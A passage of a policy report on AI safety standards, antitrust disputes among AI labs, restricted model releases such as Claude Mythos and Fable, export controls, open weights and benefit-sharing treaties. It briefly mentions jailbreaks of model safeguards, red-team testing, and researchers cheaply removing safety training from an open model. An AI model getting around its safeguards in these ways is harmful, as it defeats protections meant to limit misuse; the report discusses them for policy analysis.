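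Common standards can also replace several different ones. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, refer to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and say that firms are unsure which to follow. They argue that consistent rules make it easier for new firms to enter a market. Google's charitable arm funded their report, and Google would also save money if rules matched across countries, but a simple calculation supports their argument. If five countries each required their own $200,000 test, a developer with $5 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent of it on tests to sell in all five, compared with 4 per cent if all five accepted the same test.

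### Cohere and the American labs

In early September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for government regulation to keep AI's capabilities in balance with safety. He also asked for "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell. The waiver would let the leading companies coordinate a slowdown, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

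Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading American labs "a cartel by any other name" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay Cohere published on 13 September. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails and says this has never been the dispute. He objects to a few dominant companies using fear to escape competition law, writing the rules for everyone else and deciding how fast the technology advances.

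Gomez's main historical example is the credit rating agencies. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez leaves out that the Commission recognised several more agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, which then disappeared through mergers. The example also works better as a warning about auditors than about standards. Under the White House commitment, each AI company will hire its own auditor, much as bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

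Amodei has responded that the waiver would be narrow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin work. He later wrote of a "narrow middle path" on which no company or country gains too much power. These answers, and OpenAI's stated aim that its voluntary standards favour no company, show that the labs are aware of the danger, but a small developer cannot work out from a promise of fairness what a test will cost.

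American officials were suspicious too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected to the companies asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation could protect them from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* calls the exemption "broad", which conflicts with Amodei's description. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the labs wanted regulatory capture, though he also thought AI needed coordinated safety work.

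On about 20 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get slower improvements for their money. Public statements in favour of a slowdown do not prove that the companies agreed on one, since each might have slowed down, or said that it would, for its own reasons.

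Cohere has its own interest in the outcome because it competes with the labs that Gomez accuses. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, describes how Cohere sells itself as an alternative for customers who do not want to depend on American providers. Cohere may win more business if those customers grow more distrustful of American labs. But a slowdown that bound only the leading labs would probably help Cohere by giving it time to catch up. Gomez therefore has more reason to fear a standard that the leading labs write and every developer must follow than such a slowdown.

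### Motive and merit

Neither side's motives show whether a rule is good. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but the limits still protected the ozone layer. A better test is whether the rule reduces risk and whether a cheaper rule could reduce it as much.

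Suppose a country has ten large AI developers and 200 small ones. Under the first proposal, every developer pays $1 million for an outside evaluation, which prevents 100 serious incidents a year. Under the second, only the large developers need the outside evaluation, while the small ones run a public test that costs them $50,000 each. This proposal prevents 98 incidents a year. The first proposal costs small developers an extra $190 million, or $95 million for each of the two additional incidents it prevents. If a typical incident does $1 million of damage, the second proposal is much better, even if a large developer lobbied for it. The first may be worth the extra money if the two incidents could each kill thousands of people, even if the large developers supported it to get rid of their rivals.

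The test is harder to apply to a slowdown. An agreement among four labs would reduce risk only if it gave them time to fix real dangers and nobody else overtook them in the meantime. There may also be less drastic options. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the labs more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. If they can lawfully share test methods and warnings about dangerous flaws, they need a waiver only for what they cannot do now, such as agreeing on release dates. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether such agreements need special protection.

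Someone also has to estimate how much risk each rule would prevent, and the developers have much of the data. If a regulator relies on the developers' estimates, the rule they prefer may always pass the test. Independent researchers' estimates can also differ widely, as they have for a limit on a poison in peanuts.

### The European limit on aflatoxin

Aflatoxins are poisons that certain fungi produce on crops such as maize and groundnuts (peanuts), and they can cause liver cancer. Before 2002, European countries set their own limits for aflatoxin B1, the most toxic kind, ranging from 1 to 25 parts per billion in edible groundnuts. In April 2002, the EU adopted a common limit of 2. The guideline of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, allows the equivalent of about 10.

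Before the change, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001) predicted in *A race to the top?* that exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts from nine African countries to 15 European ones would be $670 million, or 64 per cent, lower than under the Codex guideline. The stricter limit would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or about one death every two years in the EU of that time, which had some 375 million people.

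Their trade figures are consistent with one another. The table shows their estimates in millions of dollars a year, using the breakdown in Norbert Wilson's *A review of empirical studies of the trade and economic effects*.

| Exports to Europe | Actual, 1998 | New EU limit | Codex guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 298 | 121 | 500 |
| Nuts and dried fruit | 472 | 252 | 538 |
| Total | 770 | 373 | 1,038 |

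The last two totals differ by $665 million, which is 64 per cent of $1,038 million. But most African exporters had never sold under the Codex guideline, since many European countries were already stricter. Compared with actual trade in 1998, the predicted loss was about $400 million. Norbert Wilson reports that the EU limit would save 2.3 lives per billion compared with the Codex guideline, and 0.9 compared with the old national limits. These figures differ by 1.4, so he may have mistaken the expected deaths under two of the limits for lives saved. *Balancing Risk Reduction and Benefits from Trade in Setting Standards* (Wilson and Otsuki, 2003) repeats the figure of 1.4.

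Xiong and Beghin (2012), in *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?*, later checked what had happened to the groundnut trade and found that the regulation had no significant negative effect. *Aflatoxin Redux* (Xiong and Beghin, 2010), an earlier version of the study, explains why their result was so different.

Otsuki and his co-authors had data on trade from 1989 to 1998 but on each country's limit for only one year, so they could compare strict countries with lax ones but not the same country before and after a change. If a strict country bought few African groundnuts because it had no large port, a comparison with a lax country that had one would wrongly blame the limit. Xiong and Beghin had data up to 2006, so they could see what happened after 2002. When they ignored lasting differences between importing countries, a limit that was 10 per cent stricter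 was associated with almost 10 per cent less trade in edible groundnuts. The harmful effect disappeared when they allowed for those differences.

The earlier study of groundnuts also left out pairs of countries that did not trade. These pairs made up 88 per cent of Xiong and Beghin's records for edible groundnuts, and a strict limit might be why some of them never started trading. Xiong and Beghin included them and still found no sign that the limit had kept African exporters out. Of their 36 estimates, four, all for groundnut oil, showed that a stricter limit reduced trade, and two showed that it increased trade.

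They think the main obstacle was supply within Africa. Exporters had too few good groundnuts to sell, and some shipments contained so much aflatoxin that they would have failed even the Codex guideline. A less plausible explanation, in their view, is that European shoppers bought more groundnuts because they trusted the stricter limit, which offset the extra cost.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Xiong and Beghin re-examined a companion study of groundnuts, not the study of cereals, fruit and nuts that produced the $670 million figure. The losses that Norbert Wilson reports for the companion study imply that the groundnut exports it valued were worth less than $1 million in 1998. His review also suggests that the larger study allowed for differences between importing countries, so the main criticism may not apply to it. There may also be a real loss even when a result is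 not statistically significant. One of Xiong and Beghin's estimates for groundnut oil, if correct, would mean that a 10 per cent stricter limit cut trade by about 13 per cent.

Even if the forecast was right, African farmers did not necessarily lose $670 million. Norbert Wilson notes that exporters can send food that Europe rejects to less strict countries, perhaps for a lower price. *Trade Costs and Demand-Enhancing Effects of Agrifood Standards* cites later studies of food standards in general, in which standards increased trade, reduced it or made no difference. In a doctoral dissertation on the EU limit, Agyekum found that tightening it hurt groundnut exporters in the United States and elsewhere but helped those in China.

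Looser standards do not always help poorer producers either. Wilson and Otsuki estimated that if six importing countries adopted the looser Codex guideline for an antibiotic in beef, trade would grow by 57 per cent, but the low-income countries in their sample would export less. Rich countries' exporters would gain most of the new sales.

If the forecast of large losses was right, the Codex guideline would have been a cheaper rule than the EU limit and offered almost the same protection. If Xiong and Beghin are right about exports in general, the stricter limit cost Africa little, and even a small health gain might justify it. Neither result means that the limit did much for Africans' own health. Many Africans eat far more aflatoxin than Europeans do, and a European import rule does not cover food that stays in Africa.

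The groundnut study suggests looking at obstacles other than standards that hold back small AI developers. A developer in Bamako who cannot get chips or reliable electricity would gain little from an exemption from safety tests.

### What trade rules can prevent

The WTO rules that encourage governments to adopt international standards also limit the safety regulations governments may impose. Under Article 2.2 of the agreement on technical barriers to trade, a regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. This is close to asking whether a cheaper rule would work as well. Under a separate agreement on food safety, a country may be stricter than the international standard, but Wilson and Otsuki explain that it needs a scientific justification if the stricter rule creates an obstacle to trade.

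Japan's restrictions on American apples show why the science matters. Wilson and Otsuki cite an estimate that the restrictions had the same effect as a 27.2 per cent tariff in the mid-1990s, which was higher than Japan's actual tariff. The restrictions were also estimated, in the same research, to have saved 26 per cent of Japan's apple crop from the disease fire blight. That would have been a good reason for them, but in 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan lacked sufficient scientific evidence for the restrictions. Healthy, mature apples were very unlikely to spread the disease.

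A poorer country can win such a case and still gain little. In 2009, the United States banned clove cigarettes because the flavour appealed to young people, but it exempted menthol. Indonesia made most of the clove cigarettes, while American companies made most of the menthol ones. In 2012, the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had discriminated against Indonesia. The United States kept the ban, and the two governments settled the dispute in 2014.

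These rules may protect small AI developers even less. Only a government can bring a WTO case, so a start-up in Jakarta would have to persuade Indonesia to act for it. The agreement's main duties fall on governments, so they probably wouldn't apply to a voluntary pact among American companies. A government defending an AI rule would also have less evidence than Japan had about apples, because nobody has yet measured how much a given test reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Without that evidence, judges might have to accept nearly every rule or reject nearly every rule.

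### Remedies and their limits

Exempting small firms is the simplest remedy, but it can leave dangerous systems uncovered. Five people could build a medical chatbot that harms thousands of patients. A fixed cut-off also discourages growth. If the $1 million evaluation applied only to firms with revenue above $5 million, a firm that grew from $4.9 million to $5.1 million would gain $200,000 in revenue but have to spend $1 million on the evaluation. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this. The EU AI Act moves towards this by requiring lower conformity assessment fees for small firms, though the discount does not cover the time their staff spend on documents.

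Exempting low-risk systems makes more sense. A tool that corrects spelling does not need the same evaluation as one that recommends drugs, whoever makes it. Standards that apply only to frontier models would spare most small developers and put most of the cost on the companies that helped to write them. But large firms will lobby over where high risk begins, too. The developer of the Twi health assistant would still face the full cost of evaluation, since its product is risky even though the company is small. A public laboratory could test such systems for free. Fifty tests a year at $1 million each would cost $50 million, which a group of governments or a levy on the largest developers could pay for.

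Publishing standards for free would help small firms and critics. Some organisations, such as ITU, already give away most of their technical standards. Standards bodies funded by sales would need other income. If a standard sold 10,000 copies a year at $200 each, its publisher would lose $2 million a year by giving it away. Large AI companies could easily replace the money, but the body would then depend on the firms whose behaviour it is supposed to limit.

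Paying experts from poorer countries to attend meetings would give those countries a better chance to object to costly clauses. The UN's food and health agencies set up a trust fund in 2003 to help them take part in Codex. But the EU had set stricter aflatoxin limits than the Codex guideline the year before, and a funded seat on an international committee does not help an exporter much if its largest customer ignores the committee. Lewis and colleagues add that standards work is long and highly technical, so paying for one trip to Geneva would not be enough.

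Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's test results, so a developer that passes a test in Nairobi does not have to pay for the same test in Paris. This would help small exporters most, because they have the fewest sales over which to spread the cost of repeated tests. It works only if the countries trust one another's laboratories. Rich countries may recognise each other first and leave Kenya out, which would put Kenyan developers at a greater disadvantage. Developers could also seek out the least demanding laboratory. Governments could reduce both problems by publishing the criteria that a laboratory must meet, accepting any laboratory that meets them, and retesting a random sample of the systems it has passed. One of Gomez's complaints was that the US regulator did not publish such criteria for rating agencies, and publishing criteria would address that complaint whatever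 his reasons for making it.

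## When safety rules limit access

A safety standard can reduce people's access to AI even if it costs developers nothing. The argument that safety standards help everyone share in AI's benefits depends on the assumption that the rules do not take access away from those who need it. That assumption is hardest to defend for technology that can both help and harm. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to fix can also find them for someone who wants to shut the hospital down.

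### A million users and one disaster

Suppose a million people use a powerful AI model for a year and each gains $100, for a total of $100 million. Each user also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion in harm with it. On average, one user will do so, making the expected harm $1 billion, ten times the benefit. If the developer can only release the model to everyone or to no one, it should not release the model.

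Restricting access improves the ratio of benefit to harm only if it selects users who are less dangerous or have more to gain. If the average user brings $100 in benefit and $1,000 in expected harm, a release to only 1,000 people chosen at random would still be expected to do ten times as much harm as good.

Suppose safeguards cut each user's chance of causing a disaster twentyfold, to one in 20 million. Expected harm falls to $50 million, and the release produces an expected net gain of $50 million. With a tenfold cut, the release would only break even. Safety and access do not compete here, because a million people can have the model only with the safeguards. If a government would otherwise ban the model, a standard that requires the safeguards widens access.

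Safeguards also block some harmless requests. If this reduced users' benefit by 5 per cent, the net gain would fall to $45 million, and if it halved the benefit, there would be no net gain.

These totals count everyone's gains and losses equally, which governments rarely do. Suppose 5 per cent of users live in the developer's home country, but 40 per cent of the harm would fall there. Even with the safeguards, that country can expect to gain $5 million and lose $20 million. A government that considered only its own citizens would block the model, although the world as a whole would gain $50 million. Such a government might also allow a release that does more harm than good. If the home country had 60 per cent of the users and 5 per cent of the harm, its citizens would gain $60 million and lose $50 million from a release without safeguards, while the world as a whole would lose $900 million.

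Nobody knows the real probabilities, and being off by a factor of ten or twenty is enough to reverse the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that attackers have no alternative. If half of them could get the same help from another model, withholding this one would prevent only half the harm.

### One model in two forms

Developers have begun to decide which users get which capabilities. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This was a restricted release, in which a developer makes a model available only to selected users because it judges general availability too risky. Within two months, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

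On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards pass questions on some topics, such as hacking, to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and some of the questions passed on are harmless. A small group of defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its 5.2 models in November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned something similar for its Astra model, with only trusted testers getting its strongest hacking abilities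 at first.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from giving a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version in less than three months. That is good evidence that safeguards can widen access, but weaker evidence that anyone knows how strong they need to be. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had by then spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but no published standard defined how robust the safeguards had to be before release.

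### Who got Mythos first

The first group of Mythos users apparently included no European institutions (Payment Expert, 2026). It did include the American bank JPMorgan Chase, and Bank of America had taken part from the beginning, according to Retail Banker International. In early May, European finance ministers pressed Anthropic to admit European companies. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, said that the companies needed the model to protect themselves, and officials complained that they were judging the risk from rumours, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). The ministers also worried that European firms would fall behind their American competitors. The White House opposed wider access. In a press conference transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), a reporter also observes that access to Mythos seemed to vary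 considerably between countries.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name them, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list of 15 countries. Nine are European, including the UK, France and Germany, and the other six are Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. The list may be incomplete, but all the countries on it except India are high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America. TechCrunch, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, called them "countries friendly to the U.S."

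People without access to the model can still benefit from it. Many partners maintain software that organisations around the world use, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. If a partner fixes a flaw in an operating system, a hospital in Malawi that uses it gets the repair with its next update. But the hospital gets no help with a patient-record system that a local firm wrote.

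Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government did not explain the danger in its letter. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

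Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join, but Anthropic then told it that it would not get access. The suspension was temporary, but it showed customers abroad that they could lose a model without warning, even if they had done nothing wrong.

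### Telling safety from rivalry

A government may describe a restriction as a safety measure when its main purpose is to stay ahead of another country. One way to tell is to consider whether the restriction depends on the user's nationality. Safety can explain it if a citizen who posed the same danger would also be restricted, and a foreigner who met the same safeguards would be exempt. If changing only the user's nationality would change the result, rivalry is the more likely explanation.

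The test needs care because nationality can affect how dangerous a user is. American courts can punish an American who misuses a model more easily than someone in a country that will not extradite. Some governments can also order their companies to hand over technology. In the earlier example, each user gains $100 and causes $50 in expected harm when safeguards are in place, so excluding foreign users makes sense on safety grounds only if they are more than twice as dangerous as the average user. A government that excludes them should have some evidence of this.

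Fable's safeguards pass the test because they apply to everyone. The June order fails it, at least on the public evidence, because it named only foreigners, though a jailbreak works just as well for Americans. The government may have known more than it disclosed, and Anthropic was not neutral, since it was losing customers. Still, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their AI users' nationality.

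The American chip rule of 19 November has more mixed effects. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and developers train frontier models on many times that number. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

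The safety argument for such a rule is that anyone with enough chips can train a dangerous model without safeguards, and governments can count chips more easily than they can inspect code. The rule also depends partly on what the chips are used for. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. But companies with American headquarters don't need licences for the five added countries if they file monthly reports. If an American company and an Indonesian company each ran a data centre in Jakarta with the same chips, serving the same Indonesian hospitals, only the Indonesian company would need a licence, even if it offered to file the same reports.

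The official aims are mixed as well. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, cites national security, but its mission also includes promoting American leadership in technology. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the existing ban on selling the best chips to China as an attempt to keep an edge over a rival. In January 2026, the US government began to consider some sales to China case by case. One condition, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, was sufficient supply in the United States, but a US shortage does not make a Chinese buyer more dangerous. A rule from January 2025, since rescinded, came closer to passing the test. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it sorted countries into tiers but offered chips and models to destinations that accepted security conditions.

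A restriction that fails the test may still be defensible, since a government can reasonably worry about a rival's army. But it is then a defence policy, and officials should not present the burden it places on a Chinese hospital or a Brazilian university as necessary to make AI safe for everyone.

### A secret about encryption

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses that they had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

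Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was in June, because attackers could use a published method at once, while replacing encryption takes years. Anthropic's earlier behaviour also supports the safety explanation. In July it published two cryptographic attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. Anyone can protect their systems without seeing the secret methods by adopting the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which do not share the weaknesses.

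But governments learned of the discovery in different ways. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. A government without such a partner may have had to rely on the public announcements. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the US government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He wants NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, to speak for the government instead of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects American secrets but also intercepts other countries' messages, so it can gain from a weakness that a foreign ministry does not know about.

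A late warning can leave a government's messages exposed. Suppose a small country's foreign ministry needs two years to replace its encryption, and a hostile intelligence service will discover the weakness in three. If the ministry learns today which systems are exposed, it finishes with a year to spare. If it learns in eighteen months, it finishes six months too late, and the service can read messages sent in those six months as well as any older ones it has stored. Ordinary people have less to fear, since the British agency does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

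The rules themselves are also secret. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays Axios's description of the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the laboratories stop AI research on cryptography, which he thinks is unwise and will not work. There may be good safety reasons for stopping this research, but people outside the government cannot check whether a rule is motivated by rivalry if they cannot read it.

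### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models would avoid most of these disputes, because no company or government would have to decide who can use them. A clinic that had built a tool on Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June, but a tool built on a downloaded model would have kept working. Developers in Accra can train an open model on medical texts in Twi without permission, and patients' records can stay in the building. Rival companies can also host the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Users still need computers and electricity. But for people in countries that no leading developer considers an important market, open weights are probably the best alternative to waiting for approval.

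In July 2026, Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter in support of releasing models openly. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that the letter began with 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft, and soon had more than 50. OpenAI, Google and Cohere signed, but Anthropic did not. The letter's stated aim is a more competitive and accessible AI economy in the United States, which is much narrower than helping people in poor countries. Nvidia also sells the chips that run open models, and OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their strongest models closed. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, argued more broadly that AI "needs to be controlled by the people who use it".

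The main objection is that nobody can take an open model back. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, ban a user or repair a safeguard, but it has no control over copies that people have downloaded. People who download a model can also train its safeguards away. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter open model made by Meta for less than $200. The users most likely to do this are those the safeguards were meant to stop. A safeguard that cuts the risk twentyfold on a company's own servers might therefore hardly reduce it in a downloaded copy, and the expected harm in the example could rise back towards $1 billion a year.

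The ability to recall a model is most valuable when its developer is unsure how dangerous it is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would cause $1 billion in expected harm a year and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless. If the developer hosts the model, learns after a month whether it is harmful and withdraws it if so, the expected harm is about $8 million. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for five years, the expected harm is $500 million, which cancels out all the gains users could expect in that time.

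For less capable models, the expected benefits of openness outweigh the expected harm. If the worst any user could do was $10 million of harm, the expected harm without safeguards would be $10 million a year, compared with $100 million in benefits. Such models can probably do much of what a farmer or a nurse needs from AI. Open weights therefore make more sense for models whose worst misuse is tolerable than for models that could help someone shut down a power grid.

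Supporters of open weights can reply that closing a model only delays its spread. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and said they could release them without safeguards. On that forecast, a restricted release delays the spread by about a year at most. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Much therefore depends on how defenders use that time.

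### Middle courses

Developers can combine vetting, safeguards and delay. Suppose 10,000 vetted defenders join the million users from the earlier example and use the model without safeguards. Each defender gains $1,000 and has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. In the last row of the table, the defenders start three months before everyone else, and their repairs prevent 60 per cent of the harm that other users would later have caused. The figures are in millions of dollars for the first year.

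| Policy | Benefit | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no safeguards | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Vetted defenders only | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Everyone, with safeguards | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Defenders without safeguards, everyone else with them | 110 | 51 | 59 |
| The same, but defenders start three months earlier | 85 | 16 | 69 |

Restricting the model to defenders is safe but gives up most of the benefit. Letting them start early is worth the delay here, but would not be if their repairs prevented less than a third of the later harm in that first year. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws is now harder than finding them. If maintainers could repair 300 serious flaws a week, 10,000 would take about 33 weeks, but a three-month head start lasts only 13. Funding the people who write the repairs, many of them volunteers, might then do more good than giving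 the model to more organisations that search for flaws.

Under supervised access, the developer runs the model on its own servers, checks who the users are and watches for misuse. This lets far more people use a powerful model than limiting access to a short list of partners would, but it may still exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, which may rule the model out for a hospital that cannot legally send patients' records abroad. A programmer in Lagos who maintains widely used software alone may have no company registration or security department to show an American reviewer. A national cybersecurity agency could vouch for such people if the developer agreed to accept its word.

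A developer can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Payment Expert expected findings from the first Mythos tests to go to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from many countries. A central bank could also send its code to the developer and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The bank would have to trust a foreign company with its source code, which may be harder since the June order. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) treats technology transfer and the control of dangerous capabilities together.

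Whichever course a developer takes, it can publish its criteria for access and admit anyone who meets them, wherever they live. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not explained how it decided who kept Mythos Preview. Published criteria would not have given ENISA access, because Anthropic had to obey the order, but they would have shown whether the agency was excluded for failing a security check or for being in Europe.

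## Agreements that tie safety rules to shared benefits

Safety rules do not bring AI to people who lack it, and they can keep it from some who want it. A treaty could address both problems by giving governments access to AI, resources for building it, or money in return for a promise to keep AI systems in their countries within agreed safety limits.

Some drafts set safety rules but make only a vague commitment to share benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit the computing power that developers may use for advanced AI. Its article on benefits is a single sentence, in which states undertake to collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute them. The article sets no amounts or deadlines, so a state could claim to comply by attending one meeting a year on the subject.

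### Whether a country gains by joining

Suppose a country would have to spend $5 million a year to follow the rules, mostly on inspectors and tests, and joining would give it extra security worth $2 million a year. Joining would leave it $3 million a year worse off, so it would gain only if the other members paid it more than that each year.

The $2 million covers only the security the country gains by joining. The other members' safeguards might spare the country another $20 million a year in expected damage, but it gets that protection whether or not it joins. A government may therefore want the agreement to exist and still prefer to stay out.

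The other members will pay only if the country's compliance is worth more to them than the transfer. If compliance costs the country $3 million a year and is worth $6 million to the other members, any transfer between those amounts leaves both sides better off. A country with a chip factory or thousands of AI engineers could probably get such an offer. The compliance of a small, poor country that builds no AI might be worth only $100,000 to the others. They would have no selfish reason to pay more than that, even if the country's clinics badly needed help.

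Members can also make it expensive to stay out, for example by refusing to sell chips to non-members. Suppose joining costs the country $3 million a year. If exclusion would cost it $2.5 million a year, a transfer of just over $500,000 is enough to make it join. If exclusion would cost $4 million, it will join without a transfer, because joining is the smaller loss. Leaving aside the protection it gets whether or not it joins, it is then worse off than if nobody had proposed the agreement. Wide membership therefore does not show that an agreement benefits every member.

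### When the provider can stop paying

The country also has to trust the provider to make the promised transfer. Suppose it must first spend the $5 million on laboratories it cannot resell, and the provider has promised $4 million afterwards. The country ends up $1 million ahead if the provider pays and $3 million behind if it does not. If *q* is the chance of payment, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 2 + 4*q* − 5, which is positive only if *q* is above 75 per cent.

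If the country thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the provider will pay, the provider would have to promise more than $6 million. Distrust can therefore prevent a deal that both sides would have kept, because a provider that meant to pay would refuse to promise more than the $6 million that the country's compliance is worth to it.

The danger is greatest when one side makes a concession it cannot reverse in return for a promise the other side can break. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, long after the weapons had gone. In the case of AI, a health ministry might close its own translation project because a foreign developer had promised it a free model, then lose the model after a dispute between the two governments. Dennis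 and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits could be more vulnerable after losing them than it was before.

Paying first moves the risk from the country to the provider, since the country could keep the money and ignore the rules. Instalments reduce the risk for both. An exchange could have ten steps, each costing the country $500,000 and followed by a payment of $400,000. If the provider missed a payment, the country would lose that $400,000 and could stop before the next step. Instalments work for hiring inspectors, but not for giving up a frontier AI programme if the country's best engineers would leave as soon as it announced the first cut.

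Another solution is to let investors carry the risk. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how this worked for Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries. Donor governments signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sold bonds backed by these pledges, and Gavi received the proceeds at once, which nearly doubled its funding in the programme's first five years. If a donor had later failed to pay, bondholders could have lost money, but children would already have been vaccinated. The report suggests similar bonds for AI. They would suit data centres and training better than access to a model, which a developer can still switch off.

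### Sharing resources, access or proceeds

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of benefit sharing. A provider can share resources for developing AI, such as computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. It can also share access to finished systems or the money made from AI. The choice affects what the recipient can do without permission and what the provider can take back.

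| What the recipient gets | What it can do | What the provider can take back | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
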